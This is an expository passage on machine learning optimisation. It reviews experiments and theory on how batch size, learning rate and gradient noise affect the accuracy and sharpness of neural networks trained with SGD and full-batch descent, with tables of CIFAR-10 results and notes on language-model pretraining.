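A test of whether noise helps needs a large-batch run that is well tuned, takes as many steps as the small-batch run, and fits the training set at least as well. Smith and colleagues reported such a test in 2020. They trained a wide residual network on CIFAR-10 for 9,765 steps at each of eight batch sizes, with momentum and ghost batches of 64. For each batch size, they selected the learning rate with the best test accuracy. The table lists effective learning rates, η/(1 − m), where m = 0.9 is the momentum.

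| b | Epochs | Best effective η | b divided by effective η | Training loss | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 50 | 4 | 64 | 0.232 | 93.5% |
| 512 | 100 | 4 | 128 | 0.171 | 94.2% |
| 1,024 | 200 | 8 | 128 | 0.107 | 94.5% |
| 2,048 | 400 | 8 | 256 | 0.058 | 94.9% |
| 4,096 | 800 | 16 | 256 | 0.025 | 94.7% |
| 8,192 | 1,600 | 4 | 2,048 | 0.017 | 94.6% |
| 16,384 | 3,200 | 32 | 512 | 0.019 | 92.5% |
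| 32,768 | 6,400 | 32 | 1,024 | 0.039 | 89.9% |

Test accuracy fell by 2.4 points as the batch size rose from 2,048 to 16,384. Undertraining cannot explain the drop, because the training loss fell to a third of its value and the summed step size quadrupled. Repeated use of the same examples does not seem to be the cause either. Smith and colleagues report that shorter runs did not improve accuracy at b = 16,384. At b = 64, the same network's accuracy levelled off after 800 epochs and had not fallen after 6,400.

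This agrees with the results of Hoffer and colleagues better than it might seem. Their largest batch on CIFAR-10 had 4,096 examples, and at that size Smith and colleagues also found almost no loss of accuracy. The harm from low noise appeared only at much larger batches. Below 2,048, accuracy rose with the batch size, as Shallue and colleagues had found with a fixed number of steps.

But the ratio does not fully determine accuracy in this experiment. The run at b = 8,192 has the highest ratio in the table, yet it is more accurate than the two runs with larger batches. Smith and colleagues caution that their conclusions apply to the schedule they used, which holds the learning rate constant for half of training and then halves it at regular intervals. A more elaborate schedule might allow large batches to match the accuracy of smaller ones.

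A further experiment at b = 64 tuned the initial and final learning rates separately. For runs of more than 400 epochs, the initial rate with the best test accuracy no longer depended on the length of training, while the best final rate kept falling as training got longer. The benefit of noise therefore seems to arise early in training.

### Replacing the noise with a penalty

Even if noise helps, there may be other ways to get the same benefit. In *Stochastic Training is Not Necessary for Generalization*, Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues (2021) trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with full-batch gradient descent, changing one part of the procedure after another.

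| Training method | Epochs | Steps | Validation accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGD, b = 128 | 300 | 117,000 | 95.70% |
| Full batch, same settings | 300 | 300 | 75.42% |
| Full batch, longer training and new schedule | 3,000 | 3,000 | 87.36% |
| The same with gradient clipping | 3,000 | 3,000 | 93.85% |
| The same with a gradient penalty and doubled η | 3,000 | 3,000 | 95.54% |
| The same with the penalty on groups of 32 | 3,000 | 3,000 | 95.68% |

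Gradient clipping shortens any gradient whose norm exceeds a limit, here 0.25. It prevented the largest jumps when training became unstable and brought the training loss close to that of SGD. Accuracy was still about two points lower than with SGD, and adding the gradient penalty made up the difference.

The penalty comes from an analysis of what finite steps do on average. To a good approximation, SGD with small but finite steps follows the gradient of the training loss plus η/4 times the mean squared norm of the minibatch gradients. If b is much smaller than n, that mean is ‖∇F_S‖² + tr(C)/b, so the extra term is

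(η/4)‖∇F_S‖² + (η/4b) tr C

The second part is proportional to the noise scale and favours parameters at which the gradients of different examples are similar. Full-batch descent lacks this part, so Geiping and colleagues added it explicitly by penalizing the gradients of fixed groups of examples. Adding the penalty to SGD made almost no difference, as expected if SGD already favours such parameters.

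In the last row of the table, b/η is about 62,500 at the peak learning rate, compared with 1,280 for SGD. The summed step size is about a quarter of SGD's, even before clipping. High accuracy on this task therefore requires neither a low b/η nor a large summed step size.

These full-batch runs still used random crops and reflections of the images, which add noise. Geiping and colleagues removed this noise by training on a fixed set of ten altered copies of each image, made in advance. Full-batch training then reached 95.11% and SGD 95.20%. With no altered images, full-batch training reached 89.17% and SGD reached 90.07% after retuning.

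The results do not contradict those of Smith and colleagues, who kept the usual regularization and found that very large batches did worse. Minibatch noise is useful when nothing else has the same regularizing effect. But simple substitutes may not be enough. With the original 300-step schedule, adding random noise of equal strength to all the gradients lowered full-batch accuracy from 75.42% to 61.41%. The full-batch method is also of little practical use, because it needs ten times as many passes through the data and the penalty makes each pass require more computation.

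### When the ratio no longer controls training

The linear scaling rule follows from the diffusion model, in which b and η appear only through their ratio. Smith and colleagues show that the rule doesn't require Gaussian noise or a large batch, because the noise from many small steps adds up. The rule does require η to be far below the critical learning rate 2/a, where a is the largest curvature of the loss.

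In the earlier one-parameter calculation, the diffusion becomes less accurate closer to the limit. With curvature a, the exact variance around the minimum is the diffusion's value divided by 1 − ηa/2. The diffusion's value is about 10% too low at ηa = 0.2 and too low by a factor of two at ηa = 1. Doubling both b and η from there brings ηa to 2, where the variance is infinite even though b/η has not changed.

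Smith and colleagues saw this limit in experiments fixed at 200 epochs. The best learning rate for plain SGD was proportional to the batch size up to b = 512, and test accuracy stayed level. Above 512, the best learning rate stopped rising, so b/η increased, and accuracy fell. Momentum allowed larger effective learning rates and moved the limit to larger batches.

In neural networks, the curvature also adapts to the learning rate. During full-batch training, the sharpness, here the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, tends to rise until it reaches 2/η and then stays near that value. Under SGD it levels off lower. Liao, Kolomvaki and Kyrillidis (2026), in *SGD at the Edge of Stability*, explain the difference as follows:

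1. Suppose that ordinary gradient steps raise the sharpness at rate p. Once it exceeds 2/η, each step overshoots along the sharpest direction, and the parameters oscillate with growing amplitude x.
2. Large oscillations push the parameters towards flatter regions, which lowers the sharpness at rate qx²/2 for some constant q. The two effects balance when x² averages 2p/q.
3. Minibatch noise adds η²v to the mean of x² at every step, where v is the variance of the minibatch gradient along the sharpest direction. To keep x² at the same average, the oscillations must shrink between steps, which requires a sharpness below 2/η.
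4. If the sharpness is lower by D, each step reduces x² by a fraction of about 2ηD. Setting the loss equal to the gain gives D = ηqv/(4p).

Since v is proportional to 1/b, the drop D is proportional to η/b as long as p and q stay the same. The sharpness is 2/η − D, which also depends on η separately from the ratio. Two runs with the same ratio but different learning rates therefore settle at different sharpnesses. The limit 2/η is 200 when η = 0.01 and 100 when η = 0.02.

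Liao and colleagues tested the formula on small networks trained on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images. For a fully connected network with η = 0.01, the sharpness settled at 207.8 with full batches, 207.4 with b = 1,000 and 190.8 with b = 50. The gap below the full-batch level shrank as batch size grew, with a slope of −1.27 on a log-log plot, where the theory predicts −1. The measured noise variance v had a slope of −1.21, which accounts for most of the difference. In a convolutional network, the gap at b = 50 was much larger, with sharpness of about 131 compared with 202 for full batches.

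The formula predicts how the drop changes with b better than it predicts the size of the drop, because p is difficult to measure. The proof also assumes moderate noise and a loss surface whose shape hardly changes while the sharpness is level. Batch size had a modest effect on the fully connected network. Going from full batches to b = 50 lowered the sharpness by 17, while doubling the learning rate would lower the limit by 100.

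Adaptive optimizers such as Adam need a different ratio because they divide each step by a running estimate of the gradient's size. If noise dominates the gradient, this estimate is proportional to 1/√b, so the average progress per step is proportional to η√b. K epochs contain Kn/b steps, so total progress is proportional to η/√b. *On the SDEs and Scaling Rules for Adaptive Gradient Algorithms* (2022) derives a square-root rule for these methods, in which η grows in proportion to √b. *Adaptive Methods through the Lens of SDEs* (2024) objects to one proof of such a rule because the rescaling also changes the starting value of the running estimate, so the solution of the differential equation may change even though the equation stays the same.

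### Language models and data seen once

Image classifiers usually train for dozens or hundreds of epochs, but language model pretraining often uses most of its text about once. During the first pass, the loss on each minibatch just before the update is an unbiased estimate of the expected loss, and its gradient is an unbiased estimate of ∇F. The model has little chance to fit accidental features of the training set. For a smooth convex loss, the stability bound 2L²Kη/b is smallest when K = 1. With a single pass, the generalization gap is usually small, and the main question is how quickly SGD lowers the expected loss.

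A standard argument shows how batch size affects this speed. Suppose that F is β-smooth, single-example gradients have variance σ², and η is at most 1/β. Let G be the difference between the initial loss and the lowest possible loss. Over T steps on fresh data, the average squared norm of ∇F is then at most

2G/(ηT) + βησ²/b

To reduce this to a target ε, we can make each part equal to ε/2. The noise term then allows a learning rate η of εb/(2βσ²), so doubling the batch size doubles η and halves the number of steps, until η reaches 1/β at a batch size of 2σ²/ε. Beyond this critical batch size, the number of steps stays at 4Gβ/ε, and larger batches only use more data.

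For σ² = 10, ε = 0.01, G = 5 and β = 10, the critical batch size is 2,000. The bound then requires 200,000 steps at b = 200 and 20,000 steps at b = 2,000, both of which use 40 million examples. At b = 20,000 it still requires 20,000 steps but uses 400 million examples. Shallue and colleagues measured the same two extremes, but they also found a gradual transition between them that the bound does not reproduce.

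Their experiments included Transformers, the type of network behind current language models, on two text datasets: LM1B, with about 30 million sentences of news, and a Common Crawl collection, with about 26 billion sentences from the web. On Common Crawl, 100,000 steps with 8,192 sentences each would cover only 3% of the data. On LM1B, they could not train long enough for the validation error to stop falling. Small batches did best when training was limited to one epoch, and large batches did best when it was limited to 25,000 steps. The largest training budgets gave the lowest error.

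Large batches helped the Transformer slightly more on LM1B than on Common Crawl, although Common Crawl is about 850 times as large. This fits the formula for the critical batch size, which contains the gradient noise and the target but not the dataset size n. Narrower Transformers could use larger batches than wider ones. The best way to adapt to a larger batch was usually to increase the momentum and either keep the learning rate the same or lower it, so tuning only the learning rate would have understated the benefit of large batches.

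The critical batch size also rises as the target ε becomes stricter, which is a reason to increase the batch during training. Kondo and Iiduka (2025), in *Accelerating SGDM via Learning Rate and Batch Size Schedules*, analyse such schedules for SGD with momentum. With a fixed batch size b, their bound on the squared gradient norm never falls below σ²/b, however long training lasts or however small the learning rate becomes. They attribute this floor to their method of proof, not to the algorithm. The bound goes to zero if the batch grows, and faster if the learning rate grows too. In their experiments, growing batches also reduced the gradient of the training loss faster than fixed ones. They describe 2026 work by Islamov and colleagues, who found that fixed batch sizes reach a saturation threshold in another family of momentum methods and proposed increasing the batch adaptively.
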